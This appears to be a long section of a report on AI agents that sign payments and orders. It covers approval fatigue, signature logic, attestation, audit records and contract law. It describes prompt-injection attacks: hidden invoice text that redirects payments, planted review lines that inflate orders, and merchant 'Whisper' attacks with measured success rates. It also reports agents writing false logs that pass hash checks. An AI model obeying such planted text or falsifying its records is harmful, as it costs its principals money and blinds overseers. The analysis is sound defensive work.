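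### Reviewing only rare, expensive signatures

Companies could avoid much of the fatigue by asking people to approve only a few important signatures and applying fixed limits to the rest. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* reports Anthropic's figure that automatically approving sandboxed actions cut prompts by 84%. A cut of that size would reduce the director's 50 requests a day to eight.

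Removing harmless requests from review doesn't reduce the number of bad ones. If the number of requests reviewed each day (n) falls from 50 to 8, the share that are bad (q) rises from 1% to 6.25%, and the reviewer still sees 0.5 bad requests a day (n·q). Reviewing fewer requests therefore reduces bad signatures only if the reviewer catches a larger share of the bad ones (d).

People may review requests more carefully if they receive fewer of them. Claude Code users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans it presents for approval, which suggests that they read the plans. But a user may reject a plan because she prefers another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users would catch an attack. Even early in a session, before they were tired, testers missed about five of every six dangerous commands. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming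 tasks with an agent that sometimes produced silent defects. Participants who missed these defects were often highly confident, because they had run generic checks or misread the evidence. If there are fewer prompts, each would also need to give the reviewer better information and a specific check to perform.

The argument for reviewing only large payments is stronger when measured in money. Suppose that nine of the 15 bad requests are for 9,000 euros and six are for 300 euros. A tired director who reviews everything and catches 5% loses 78,660 euros on average. If she reviews only the large payments and catches half of the bad ones, she loses 42,300 euros on average, even though all six small ones pass. The 50% is a guess, but even at 17% she would lose less, about 69,000 euros. Because payments of 9,000 euros are rare, she also has time to phone the supplier about each one, which she couldn't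 do 50 times a day.

An attacker who knows the threshold will stay below it. If the director reviews every payment above 1,000 euros, a redirected agent can request ten payments of 900. The agent should therefore need her approval once its unreviewed payments reach 1,000 euros in a day. That limit is the cap c in the earlier worst-case formula. Any payment to a new account should also need her approval, whatever the amount.

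Some dangerous signatures have no obvious monetary value, such as one on a commit that adds a backdoor in a single line. A token permit moves no money when the owner signs it, so a rule based on the amount leaving the wallet would never ask for her approval. The rule would have to use the most that anyone could move with the signed object, which Closure already computes for the types it covers. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often. That is a sensible way to supervise work they can undo, but interrupting an agent after it has signed a release or a transfer doesn't undo the signature.

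## What the recipient can infer from a valid signature

Once an agent has signed and sent a message, the recipient must decide whether to act on it. The bank has the order for 9,000 euros, the customer has an email announcing new bank details, and the code reviewer has a commit with a "Verified" badge. Each can run Verify and get 1, but that result doesn't establish whether the person or company behind the key wants them to act on the message.

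### Five claims about one payment order

For the bank, the claims form a ladder, from what the mathematics shows to what the company wants. Each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence the bank needs | How it can be false although the signature verifies |
|---|---|---|
| This key signed these bytes | The public key, the order and the signature | Only if someone has broken the signature scheme |
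| The key belongs to the company | A certificate, or the bank's own file on the customer | An impostor registered the key |
| The company authorised the agent to sign this | A delegation or mandate that covers the order and is still in force | The order exceeds the agent's limits |
| The agent chose the content without outside steering | No standard evidence exists | The invoice contained a hidden instruction |
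| The company wanted this payment | The company's own confirmation of this payment | Someone steered the agent, or it made a mistake |

A bare signature shows only that the key was used to sign those bytes. Recipients have routine ways to check who owns a key and what its owner has authorised, and designers are adapting them to agents. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes that third parties be able to verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, which person it acts for, and that it has permission for the action.

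*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) keeps ownership and permission in separate credentials. In its example, Alice owns a trading agent and lets it trade up to $50,000 between two dates. If a counterparty gets an order a day after the end date, it can reject the order because the permission has expired, and it can contact Alice because the ownership credential still names her.

The bank can skip a claim on the ladder. If the finance director confirms the payment by telephone, it no longer matters much whether anyone steered the agent. The absence of steering is only indirect evidence of what the company wanted, because an unsteered agent can still make mistakes, as Lobstar Wilde apparently did when it gave away its tokens.

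### "Says" and "speaks for"

*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) gives a logic for working out who is responsible for a request. The logic covers parties, which may be people, companies, machines, programs or keys, and the statements they make. "A says s" means that party A makes statement s. "A speaks for B", written A ⇒ B, means that whenever A says something, we may conclude that B says it too.

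A *handoff rule* produces new facts of the form A ⇒ B. If A′ speaks for A, and A′ says that B speaks for A, then B speaks for A.

Let C be the company, K its payment key, J a certificate authority's key, and m the order to pay 9,000 euros to account X. The bank reasons as follows.

1. K says m, because Verify returned 1.
2. J ⇒ C, because the bank trusts the authority to identify the company's keys.
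3. J says (K ⇒ C), because the authority signed a certificate.
4. K ⇒ C, by the handoff rule from steps 2 and 3.
5. C says m, from steps 1 and 4.

The reasoning is valid. Step 2 is a strong assumption, because an authority the bank trusts this far could certify its own key as the company's and then give orders as the company. But in the invoice attack the certificate was correct, and the bank still reached step 5.

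Lampson and colleagues explain that "A says s" means only that "we can proceed as though A has uttered s", and that A may be absent and may never have seen s. That suits a bank deciding whether to pay, but the bank can't infer from it what the finance director intended.

### The premise that fails

The agent was implicit in step 4. If we call the agent G, K ⇒ C becomes two premises, K ⇒ G and G ⇒ C. Key isolation supports K ⇒ G, because only the agent can request signatures from the key. G ⇒ C is the weak premise, because it means that for every statement s, if the agent says s, the company says s.

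The logic lets the company declare that G ⇒ C. Lampson and colleagues justify this by noting that B could instead ask A to say s, with the same effect if A is competent and accessible. For an agent, that holds only if the company would agree to everything the agent asked for. A finance director who had compared the account numbers would have refused to pay account X. So G ⇒ C may be a valid permission for the bank to act on, since the company granted it, but it's false as a description of what the company would say.

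In the logic, a key is a channel that identifies someone only if we know who can send messages on it. A finance director who types a passphrase to sign each order is the only likely sender, but if an agent holds the company's key and reads strangers' invoices, anyone who can get text into its context is a possible sender.

The logic can express the difference through quoting. "G quoting X says m" means that G says that X says m, and the bank couldn't conclude from this that the company says m. An agent that reliably labelled each order with its source would solve much of the problem. But Lampson and colleagues warn that the quoting party may be mistaken or lying, and the role-tag experiments of Ye and colleagues suggest that models often get the source wrong.

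Slides from Microsoft (2016) also define a restricted relation for a set of statements T, in which if A says something in T, B says it too. For G and C, this is written G ⇒ᵀ C, and it matches the scoped keys described earlier. If T contains only orders of up to 2,000 euros to known suppliers, the order m is outside T, so step 5 no longer follows.

A known supplier can still steer the agent within the limits. If the agent signs m′, an order to pay that supplier 1,800 euros that the company doesn't owe, m′ is in T and the bank concludes that the company says m′. T sorts statements by content, and an order that an attacker induced can be identical to one that the director wanted. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) distinguishes delegations limited by scope, by conditions, by time, by how far the delegate can pass them on, and by how many people must approve. Most of these limits have the same gap,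 because only the approvals depend on why the agent made the request. The gap closes only if T is restricted to content the company has already approved, as it is under a content commitment.

Lampson and colleagues also give the sender a more accurate name. When A delegates to B and B accepts, B can make statements as "B for A", a party distinct from both. They wanted a system to report "Abadi working through a remote machine" instead of just "Abadi". An agent G with its own key and a delegation from company C would sign as "G for C", and the bank could then set lower limits for "G for C" than for C. If the agent uses the director's own key, the bank can't set separate limits for it.

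### A valid cart that the buyer didn't choose

AP2's signed mandates give recipients good evidence of authorisation. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* tests how much that evidence proves under three kinds of attack in which a merchant writes misleading text in its own product listings. The merchant can't tamper with the buyer's request, the wallet or the model.

| Attack | What the merchant's text changes | Success with no defence | With the binding defence |
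|---|---|---|---|
| Vault Whisper | Whose payment details the agent looks up | 90% of 50 trials | Blocked by design |
| Branded Whisper | The items, prices or payee in the signed cart | 56% of 50 trials | All seven classes of change blocked |
| Selection Whisper | Which of the displayed products the agent picks | 73.3% of 90 trials | None of 68 bad carts blocked |

The Vault Whisper and Branded Whisper attacks give the agent instructions. Selection Whisper, the attack mentioned earlier, gives it only a supposed fact, such as that the cheaper product has been discontinued. The resulting cart lists a real product at its displayed price.

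These rates are for a persistent attacker. The researchers rewrote the attack text over three rounds, and the success rate rose from 32% to 90% for Vault Whisper and from 14% to 56% for Branded Whisper. They also tested the inexpensive Gemini Flash-Lite models that AP2's sample agents use by default or will move to. The Selection figure is for the newer model. The same attack succeeded against the older model in 23.3% of trials.

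A payment company that receives a signed cart can't tell from the signature how carefully the model behind it chose the products. Paying more for a model didn't reliably protect against Selection Whisper, which succeeded between 23.3% and 73.3% of the time across 17 Google models, and 67.1% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 chose the promoted product in 41.1% of trials and Claude Opus 5 in 1.2%. Opus checked availability with the merchant or suggested another option, so a model can learn to verify such a claim.

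The text's effect also depends on how it reaches the assistant. When the researchers pasted their strongest sentence into Google's consumer assistant, it recommended the cheaper item in all eight trials. When the assistant fetched the same sentence from a web page, it recommended the more expensive one in all 12. An otherwise identical page without the sentence never changed its choice.

### Binding the cart to the listing

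The paper's defence, A-VIP, treats the buyer's signed request as a grant of limited authority and checks the purchase against it. To stop the Vault Whisper attack, the wallet service identifies the user from the login session instead of letting the agent specify one, so the agent can't look up another person's card. The service then issues a single-use token that works only for one cart and one merchant.

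To stop Branded Whisper, A-VIP saves a copy of the listing when the agent displays the products. It accepts the cart only if every line item was displayed at the same price, the quantity fits the request, the total equals the sum of the line items, and the payee is the merchant that showed the product. These checks compare numbers and identities, so rewording the attack doesn't affect them. They produced no false alarms, which follows largely from the design, since an honest cart matches its listing.

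For the same reason, these checks can't stop Selection Whisper. All 68 carts from successful attacks on two models matched their listings, so the checks accepted them. A-VIP therefore asks the buyer to confirm whenever the agent picks something more expensive than the cheapest product that meets the request. That rule flagged all 68 attack carts, but it also flagged 16 of 24 honest requests for a premium product. The buyer had stated no budget in those 16 requests and had stated one in the other eight.

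The paper's claim that stating a budget removes these extra prompts without weakening the protection seems too strong. If the rule treats a budget as approval, a merchant can steer the agent to the more expensive of two products within the budget, and nobody asks the buyer. The rule also misses a promoted product that is the cheapest on display, and it depends on the buyer reading the prompt, which most of the testers in Anthropic's study apparently didn't do.

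In the terms of the logic, the binding makes T much smaller, so that it contains only carts consistent with what the merchant displayed. Selection Whisper works inside T. Every party can verify that the buyer authorised the agent and that nobody altered the cart, and the buyer still didn't get the product she would have chosen. (The merchant, who also receives the cart, knows this very well.)

### Records of what the agent read

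A company could keep a record of everything its agent read and offer it to the bank in a dispute. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a format in which each entry contains a hash of the previous entry, hashes of the inputs and a label for how far to trust each input. Entries for actions also include the tool's arguments, the approval for the action and how many times the agent has already used that approval. With such a record, an investigator could find the invoice with the white text and see that it came from outside.

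The record's value depends on which process writes it. *Janus* (2026) notes that a log written by the agent's own process lacks entries or contains false ones exactly when an injected prompt has taken over that process. Its remedy is to delay a sensitive action until the record of the decision to permit it is safely stored.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can verify without trusting the software that wrote it. Only three keep an append-only log, which the software itself writes, and one of those adds a checksum. A checksum or hash chain shows only that nobody changed the record after it was written. The researchers added a hash chain to one program's record and made the program write false records in 28 runs, leaving out the model's reply in half of them and inventing a sentence in the other half.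 The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

Careful reading didn't help much either. In a test on copies of 115 records, each with one detail altered, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% as altered and a panel of people flagged 37%. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85%, but it also flagged 42% of the genuine records.

Keeping a second record outside the agent's software worked. This record is written at the two points the software can't avoid, its calls to the model and its actions on the computer. In one test, comparing the two records mechanically exposed 64 of 66 alterations. The main check raised no false alarms on 84 genuine records. The other check flagged 15 of those, all for real gaps where one program had silently dropped the model's tool calls. The tests covered coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so longer jobs may be harder. An operator who controls both records could still falsify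 them, but the model's provider keeps its own copies, and all 708 of those matched.

With a complete and honest record, the company could prove that the agent read a stranger's invoice before signing the order, but the agent also does this before every legitimate payment. Hidden text demanding a transfer would be strong evidence of an attack, while a sentence about a discontinued product would look like any other sentence in the record.

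An investigator could go further by rerunning the agent many times with and without a suspicious passage. The shopping study did something similar in one agent framework, where the agent chose the more expensive product in 30 of 30 trials with the planted sentence and in 0 of 30 without it. That is strong evidence that the sentence steered the agent. A negative result is weaker evidence, because the investigator has to guess which passage to remove. The bank also can't wait for these tests before it pays.

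*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) suggests rerunning the model on the same inputs to check that the agent used the model it declared. If the hidden line misled the model the first time, it will probably mislead a faithful rerun too, so matching outputs don't show that the model wasn't misled.

### Proof that a guardrail ran

Attestation lets a recipient check which code produced a message. Recipients need this check because an agent can present valid credentials while running a compromised model, as *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) notes. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-step procedure that uses attestation to prove that a guardrail ran. A guardrail is a program that screens an agent's actions or answers.

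1. The developer starts a published program f in a secure enclave. It contains the guardrail and handles everything that goes into or out of the agent. The hardware computes a hash of f.
2. The developer loads the private agent into f.
3. A user sends a request x, and the agent produces a response r. The enclave's platform signs a document containing the hash of f and Hash(x, r).
4. The user checks the platform's signature, computes the hash of f from its published code, and recomputes Hash(x, r).

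The team ran OpenClaw agents this way on Amazon's cloud. The check failed in all 10 attempts where they changed the guardrail's code, all 100 where they changed a byte of the signed document, and all 100 where they altered the response. Running in the enclave made the guardrails and responses 25% to 38% slower and required a server costing $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104.

Jin and colleagues warn against advertising this as proof of safety. In their tests one guardrail, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of unsafe content and wrongly flagged 11% of safe content. If a guardrail did equally well on payment orders, of which one in 100 was bad, about 0.5% of the orders it passed would still be bad, so the proof would roughly halve the bank's risk. The scheme also requires the developer to publish the guardrail's code, so an attacker can study it.

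The signed hash covers the user's request and the final response, but not the web pages or emails that the agent read in between. Other designs attest more. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) includes the model, its data and the policy, and *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) attests whether an agent's observed actions fit the authorised job. The second design is closer to what a recipient wants, but if the job is paying invoices, a payment to a known supplier fits it no matter who prompted the payment. *VET Your Agent* (2025) lists cryptographic proofs of computation as an alternative to enclaves. These would remove the need to trust the hardware's maker, but they would prove the same kind of thing as enclaves do.

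All of these prove that a particular program produced a particular output from particular inputs. The proof also holds when a model follows a stranger's instruction, because the model is still running correctly on its inputs. Lampson and colleagues had already described machines that identify the program they run by its hash. In their account, the hash is useful when a trusted party can certify that the program meets some specification. A bank would want the specification "never acts on a stranger's instruction", but nobody can honestly certify that a current language model meets it, even one that attackers rarely fool.

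Attestation is more useful for the code around the model than for the model itself. Suppose an enclave proves that its signer signs only orders that match a hash, and the bank knows that the finance director set that hash herself. The bank then has good evidence that she chose the signed order, even if the model was badly misled.

### What to do with the message

Lampson's *Computer Security in the Real World* lists three basic security mechanisms: authentication (determining who said something), authorisation (determining who may do what) and auditing (helping people work out later what happened). Lampson separately names the danger of someone giving bad instructions to "good but gullible programs", which fits agents well. Even if a recipient thoroughly checks an agent's signature and mandate, the agent may still be such a program.

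The recipient can reasonably treat the signature as identifying who answers for the message, but should judge the content separately. Whether that party is legally liable for any loss is a separate question. A customer who gets a signed email about new bank details knows which company to call, and should use a number they already have. A code reviewer knows whose account a signed commit came from, but still has to read the change.

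A bank can't call about every payment, and it doesn't need to. Suppose a call costs 5 euros and always exposes fraud, and one in 100 orders to a new account is fraudulent. Calling is then worth the cost for orders above 500 euros. For smaller orders, the bank might hold the payment for a day so the company has time to notice any fraud.

The same separation applies when the recipient is another agent. Its host can use the signature to record who sent the message and look up what that sender may request. But the host should give the text to the model as information from that sender, with no more authority than the sender has. If the message contains a payment request, the host should check the payee and amount as it would for an unsigned invoice.

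## Intent and responsibility in law and philosophy

A company can be responsible for a message its agent signed and still object that nobody there meant to send it. How much that objection should count depends partly on whose intention, if anyone's, the signature reflects.

Suppose a finance director asks a purchasing agent to order 10 office chairs. In the routine case, the agent signs an order for 10. In the mistaken case, it misreads the request and orders 100. In the injected case, a stranger has hidden a line in a product review on the seller's website, and the line leads the agent to order 100. The seller receives identical orders in the mistaken and injected cases.

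### Whose intention the signature expresses

On one view, the signature expresses nobody's intention and shows only that someone or something used a key. Schneier (2000) argued for this in "Why Digital Signatures Are Not Signatures" (*Crypto-Gram*, November 15, 2000). A judge who sees Alice's signature on paper has reason to believe that she held the document and agreed to it, but a digital signature is no evidence that she ever saw it. Schneier concluded, "I am not signing anything; my computer is," because he had signed thousands of electronic documents without once doing the calculation himself.

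A computer might also show Alice one document and sign another, as happened to Bybit's signers. Schneier proposed giving her a small trusted device of her own, which only helps if she reads what it displays. An agent's principal usually doesn't read what the agent signs, even when every device works, so his argument applies more strongly to agents than to the people he had in mind.

The argument has two premises: a signature expresses an intention only if someone had that particular content in mind, and when an agent signs, nobody did. The first is too strict. People are normally bound by contracts they sign without reading, and the owner of a vending machine sells drinks while she is asleep. The view also treats all three chair orders alike, although the finance director did ask for the 10 chairs.

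A second view is that the intention is the principal's, formed before the agent signs. People can intend things in general terms, as when a manager agrees to pay for whatever her buyer orders. By giving the agent a key and letting sellers accept its orders, the company shows a standing intention to be bound by what the agent signs. This easily accounts for the intention behind a routine order, and behind a mistaken one if the company accepted that its agent would sometimes get things wrong.

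The injected order is a harder case. Asked whether she intended to be bound by orders that strangers dictate, the finance director would have said no. A defender can reply that wanting an order is different from accepting that others may rely on it. The company may accept responsibility towards honest sellers for orders it doesn't want, because otherwise no seller would deal with its agent. But it has no reason to accept responsibility towards a seller who planted the hidden line. So the standing intention, if it is realistic, depends on the recipient's honesty, which the signature doesn't show. It also becomes less realistic as the key becomes more powerful, because few companies that give an agent an unrestricted key have really agreed to everything the key can sign.

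A third view is that the agent itself has the intention. Functional accounts identify an intention by what it does rather than what it is made of. For Michael Bratman, intentions are parts of plans. They persist, guide later steps and rule out incompatible options. Daniel Dennett holds that we may ascribe beliefs and goals to a system when this reliably predicts its behaviour. An agent that decides to buy chairs, compares sellers and tries again after a failed payment fits both accounts reasonably well.

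One objection is that a plan that one hidden sentence can replace is too unstable to be a real intention. This isn't decisive, since con artists change people's plans too. A more serious problem is that the view is of little help to the seller. In the injected case, the agent does intend to order 100 chairs, because the stranger gave it that goal. But the seller can't learn from this what the company wants, and the agent has no money to compensate anyone.

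| Whose intention? | Routine order for 10 | Mistaken order for 100 | Injected order for 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | Shows only that the key was used | Shows only that the key was used | Shows only that the key was used |
| The principal's standing intention | The company is bound, and wanted the order | The company is bound if it accepted the risk of errors | The company is bound to an honest seller, but not to one who planted the line |
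| The agent's own | The agent means to order 10 | The agent means to order 100 | The agent means to order 100, at a stranger's prompting |

The standing-intention view is the most useful for deciding who is bound, but it explains what the company has committed to much better than it explains what anyone had in mind.

### The American statutes

The main American text is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999), a model law from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws for states to enact. According to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a commentary by the law firm Proskauer, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it.

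UETA defines an electronic signature as a sound, symbol or process that a person executes or adopts "with the intent to sign the record". The drafters note in their comments that someone may use a private key only as an access device, with no intention to sign. A valid digital signature is therefore evidence of a legal signature but may not be one. Schneier called the laws that recognise digital signatures a mistake, but he and UETA's drafters agreed on this point.

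Under section 9, a record or signature is attributable to a person if it was "the act of the person". The drafters include the acts of a person's *electronic agent*, a program that acts without an individual's review. They regard such a program as a tool, and give the example of a computer that sends purchase orders when stock runs low. All three chair orders would probably be attributable to the company on this basis. The effect of an attributed signature depends on the context, the parties' agreement and other law. The drafters note that a person may still establish "fraud, forgery, or other invalidating cause". A company whose agent obeyed a hidden line would presumably try to establish one of these.

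Under Section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew about their actions or reviewed the terms. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14* enacts this rule in the same words. The drafters respond to the objection that a contract needs human intention by saying that the intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine". This is very close to the standing-intention view.

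The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act's treatment of an electronic agent as its user's tool fits a stock-ordering computer better than a language model. The computer's owner chose the stock level at which it reorders, so the order follows from her decision. Nobody at a company using a language model chose a rule under which a sentence in a product review increases an order tenfold. The Act's drafters assumed in 1999 that electronic agents act only within preset programming. They expected that artificial intelligence might produce agents able to act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts to interpret the definition of "electronic agent" accordingly.

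The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, codified in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, uses nearly the same definitions, and an electronic signature again requires a person with the intent to sign. The Act also stops courts from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". It leaves other law to determine when an action is attributable.

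UETA has a rule on errors, but it covers only those an individual makes when dealing with someone else's automated system. If the finance director types 100 instead of 10 on a seller's automated website, and the site gave her no chance to correct the error, she can avoid the order. To do so, she must notify the seller promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the chairs, and not have benefited from them. If her own agent makes the same error, the general law of mistake applies, which may be less generous.

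The drafters wanted this rule to encourage sellers to add a confirmation screen. The screen protects a person who mistyped a number, but a redirected agent that reaches it will probably confirm the attacker's order.

### Signatures and seals in the EU

The EU's eIDAS Regulation of 2014 distinguishes electronic signatures from electronic seals, while American law puts both under one heading. Only a natural person can sign with an electronic signature. A legal person, such as a company, instead creates a seal, which is meant to ensure a document's origin and integrity. A *qualified* signature, one that meets the regulation's strictest requirements, has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. A qualified seal creates a presumption that the data is intact and came from the company.

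"Seal" is a better term for most of what a company's agent produces. When the agent seals an order for 100 chairs, the seal supports the claims that the order came from the company and that nobody changed it afterwards. Both claims are true whether the order was routine or resulted from an injected instruction, and neither implies that a person read it. Whether a sealed order binds the company to buy the chairs depends largely on national contract law.

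The regulation's requirements are harder to meet if the agent signs with the finance director's personal key instead. For an advanced signature, the level below a qualified one, the regulation requires signing data that the signatory can use under her "sole control" with a high level of confidence. That is difficult to claim if an agent can obtain signatures without her knowledge. The requirement for seals mentions the company's control but omits the word "sole", which leaves more room for automated signing.

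### The Model Law on Automated Contracting

In July 2024 the UN Commission on International Trade Law adopted a model law written with artificial intelligence in mind. It has legal force only in countries that enact it. The law, published with an official guide (UNCITRAL, 2025), applies to systems that act without a person's review, including those whose output isn't predictable from their input.

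Article 7 handles attribution in four steps.

1. If the parties to a contract agreed on a procedure for attributing a system's actions, that procedure applies.
2. Otherwise, the action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose.
3. An unexpected outcome isn't enough on its own to defeat attribution.
4. Other law decides the consequences, including liability.

According to the guide, attribution identifies the person "behind" the output, not the system, which has "no independent will". Attribution requires no finding about what that person was thinking. The working group considered adding a rule on how to determine a user's state of mind. One suggestion was to look at how the system was designed and the circumstances in which someone put it into use. The group dropped the idea because national requirements vary so much, and left the question to judges.

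For the second step, finding the person who uses the system for a given purpose, the guide suggests looking at who deployed it, who controlled its settings and the action, and who benefited. A company could argue that a stranger who injected an order controlled the action and was in effect the user for that order. This argument probably fails because the company deployed the agent and set its limits, and the guide addresses third-party interference under Article 8, which applies only once an action has been attributed to a party.

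Under the same test, the responsible person may not be the one whose key was used. If a consumer's shopping agent signs its web requests with the operator's key, the signature identifies the operator, but an order placed for the consumer may well be attributable to the consumer.

Article 8 is an optional provision for countries that want a specific rule on unexpected actions. Under it, whoever uses an automated system bears the risk of its output by default, but the other party cannot rely on an action if two conditions hold.

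- The party to whom the action is attributed could not reasonably have expected it.
- The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the first party didn't expect it.

Both conditions are open to dispute in the case of the injected order. A seller could argue that prompt injection is so well documented that no company can call its effects unexpected. Accepting that argument would make the article useless against the kind of interference it is meant to cover. The guide records a narrower reading from the drafting, in which an action is unexpected if the party would have refused the contract or insisted on fundamentally different terms had it known of the action from the outset. On that reading the company has a good case, because it would have refused to buy 100 chairs. A court might be less sympathetic if the company had ignored obvious precautions.

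The second condition depends on the seller. If he planted the line, he knew. If he is honest and often gets orders for 100 chairs, he has no reason to suspect anything and can rely on the order. An honest seller whose customer has bought exactly 10 chairs every year falls between these two cases.

### Quoine v B2C2

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counts when two programs make a contract and one side claims a mistake. The case involved neither a language model nor an attacker.

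Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also its main trader. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed Quoine's orders. The program lost access to outside prices, and orders on the exchange thinned out. The exchange's software then classified some customers trading with borrowed money as unable to repay it, and automatically placed orders to close their positions.

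B2C2, another trader, had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether so that its software would always have a price. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin at the market rate, for about 3,093 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the buyers had traded under a mistake. Under Singapore's common law, such a mistake can void a contract if it concerns a term and the other side actually knew of it. A more flexible rule in equity can apply if the other side ought to have known, but it also requires unconscionable conduct. Neither company knew about the trades until they had happened, so the majority looked to the people behind the programs. For deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input, it considered the programmer's knowledge from the time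 of programming until the contract was made. It asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would accept the offer, and had meant to exploit this.

B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had written the software. The trial judge found that he had added the price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, with no plan to profit from others' errors. The Court of Appeal accepted this finding and held that the contracts were valid and that Quoine had broken its agreement by cancelling them.

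One of the majority's hypotheticals resembles prompt injection. B lies to A, and because of the lie A accepts an offer from C on terms A would otherwise have refused. If C neither knew about the lie nor took part in it, the contract between A and C stands. If B is the stranger who wrote the review, A is the company and C is an honest seller, the company has to take the chairs or negotiate its way out. The company has one argument that Quoine's customers lacked. The majority thought the customers were mistaken about how the platform would work, which isn't a term of a trade, whereas the number of chairs is a term of an order. The company would still have to show that the seller knew of its mistake.

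The method applies less well to the agent itself. The majority repeatedly tied its reasoning to deterministic programs, whose output can be traced to a programmer's choice. No programmer chose to make the model obey this review, and the company that deployed the model didn't train it. The part about later knowledge applies better. If the seller later discovers the hidden line and keeps his shop running to collect the oversized orders, he can't defend himself by saying his software was written innocently.

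Judge Mance dissented. According to *Algorithmic Contracts*, a commentary on the case, he would have allowed a court to set the contract aside if a reasonable person aware of the circumstances would have found it obvious that a fundamental error had occurred. His test is close to Article 8, which does not require unconscionable conduct and depends on what was expected when the action happened. This approach seems better for agents built on language models, because the court can judge the order without reconstructing what a programmer foresaw.

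### Non-repudiation and the reply from risk

In 2000, Adrian McCullagh and William Caelli argued that non-repudiation means something different in law than in cryptography, where it means that signers can't later deny having signed. In law, a person can always dispute a handwritten signature as a forgery, or because someone obtained it by fraud or undue influence. The technical meaning would move the burden of proof from the person relying on the signature to the person whose key made it. They thought this was unjustified unless the signer had a trustworthy system for signing.

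When injected instructions make an agent sign an order, the company can't honestly deny that its key signed it, but it can truthfully deny that anyone there chose to place it. The technical meaning of non-repudiation misses this difference. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) follows the legal meaning. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, which drafted it, gave security procedures, including encryption, no presumption in their favour and treated them as one way of proving where a record came from.

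A legal system can assign a loss without finding an intention, which is the reply to Schneier and to McCullagh and Caelli. Under UNCITRAL's older Model Law on Electronic Commerce, for example, the recipient may in some circumstances treat a message as the named sender's even if an unauthorised person is proved to have sent it. Because the parties know in advance who bears that risk, the sender has a reason to guard the means of sending.

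Payment orders in the United States work similarly, but UETA leaves them to Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, so the invoice attack would fall under different rules from the chair order. Broadly, if a bank and a business customer have agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, the bank can treat an order as the customer's even if nobody authorised it. The rule has exceptions, but it doesn't start from whether the customer intended to pay.

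This reply is persuasive in disputes over money between businesses. It doesn't show that the company meant to buy the chairs, and it would be a poor basis for punishing anyone. A prosecutor who accuses the finance director of ordering illegal goods has to prove what she knew, and her agent's signature is weak evidence of that. Her recorded approval of the particular order would be better evidence, if the approval prompt showed her what she was approving.

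### Who should bear the loss

The attacker should pay, but the victims often can't find him. That leaves the principal, the agent's provider and the party that relied on the signature. For one kind of transmission error, UETA sensibly places the risk on the party that was in the best position to avoid it.

In an invented example of the test, one chair order in 1,000 is injected and costs 3,000 euros when it succeeds, an average loss of 3 euros per order. The company can check orders against its usual quantities for 20 cents each and stop 80% of the bad ones. For 5 cents per order, the provider can add a filter that stops half of the bad ones. The seller can confirm every order by telephone for 4 euros each and stop all the bad ones. The example assumes that the check and the filter fail independently.

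| Precaution | Cost per order | Expected loss left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | €3.00 | €3.00 |
| Seller telephones | €4.00 | €0 | €4.00 |
| Provider's filter | €0.05 | €1.50 | €1.55 |
| Company's check | €0.20 | €0.60 | €0.80 |
| Filter and company's check | €0.25 | €0.30 | €0.55 |

If the seller bore the loss, he would do nothing to prevent it, because telephoning costs more than it saves. If the company bears the loss, it will run its check, and should also be willing to pay for the provider's filter, which costs 5 cents and saves it a further 30. This supports making the principal responsible to an honest recipient. The principal also chose to give the agent a key, and can limit what the key signs.

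The argument depends on the company being able to tell whether the filter works. Often it can't, so it won't pay extra for a good one, and the provider has little reason to build it. This supports making providers share the loss when they leave out a protection that they promised or that customers reasonably assumed they had. In the Bankrbot theft, the provider's rewrite had removed a block on replies from Grok. The provider could easily have kept the block, and users had no way to add it themselves. UNCITRAL's new model law leaves a user's claim against a provider to other law, so the outcome may depend on the provider's terms of service and any applicable consumer protection.

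A consumer has a stronger case against the provider than a company does. Someone who lets a shopping agent buy her coffee has no purchasing department and probably can't judge how well the model resists injected text. Holding her responsible to honest shops would still work if the provider had to reimburse her for losses above a modest amount.

The recipient should bear the loss if he planted the text, knew about it, skipped an agreed check, or ignored an order that was plainly out of character. A merchant whose misleading listing steers an agent to a more expensive product counts as having planted the text, even though the cart is authentic and the merchant charges the displayed price.

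Businesses can settle much of this in advance. Under the Model Law, their agreement overrides the default rules on attribution and unexpected actions. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, are drafting standard terms for the European Law Institute, which has not yet approved them. In 2025 the institute adopted separate model rules for the digital assistants that consumers use. The company and its chair supplier could agree, for instance, that an order for more than 20 chairs counts only after the supplier has confirmed it by telephone. If the supplier ships 100 chairs without calling, the supplier bears the loss, regardless of how the order came to be signed.
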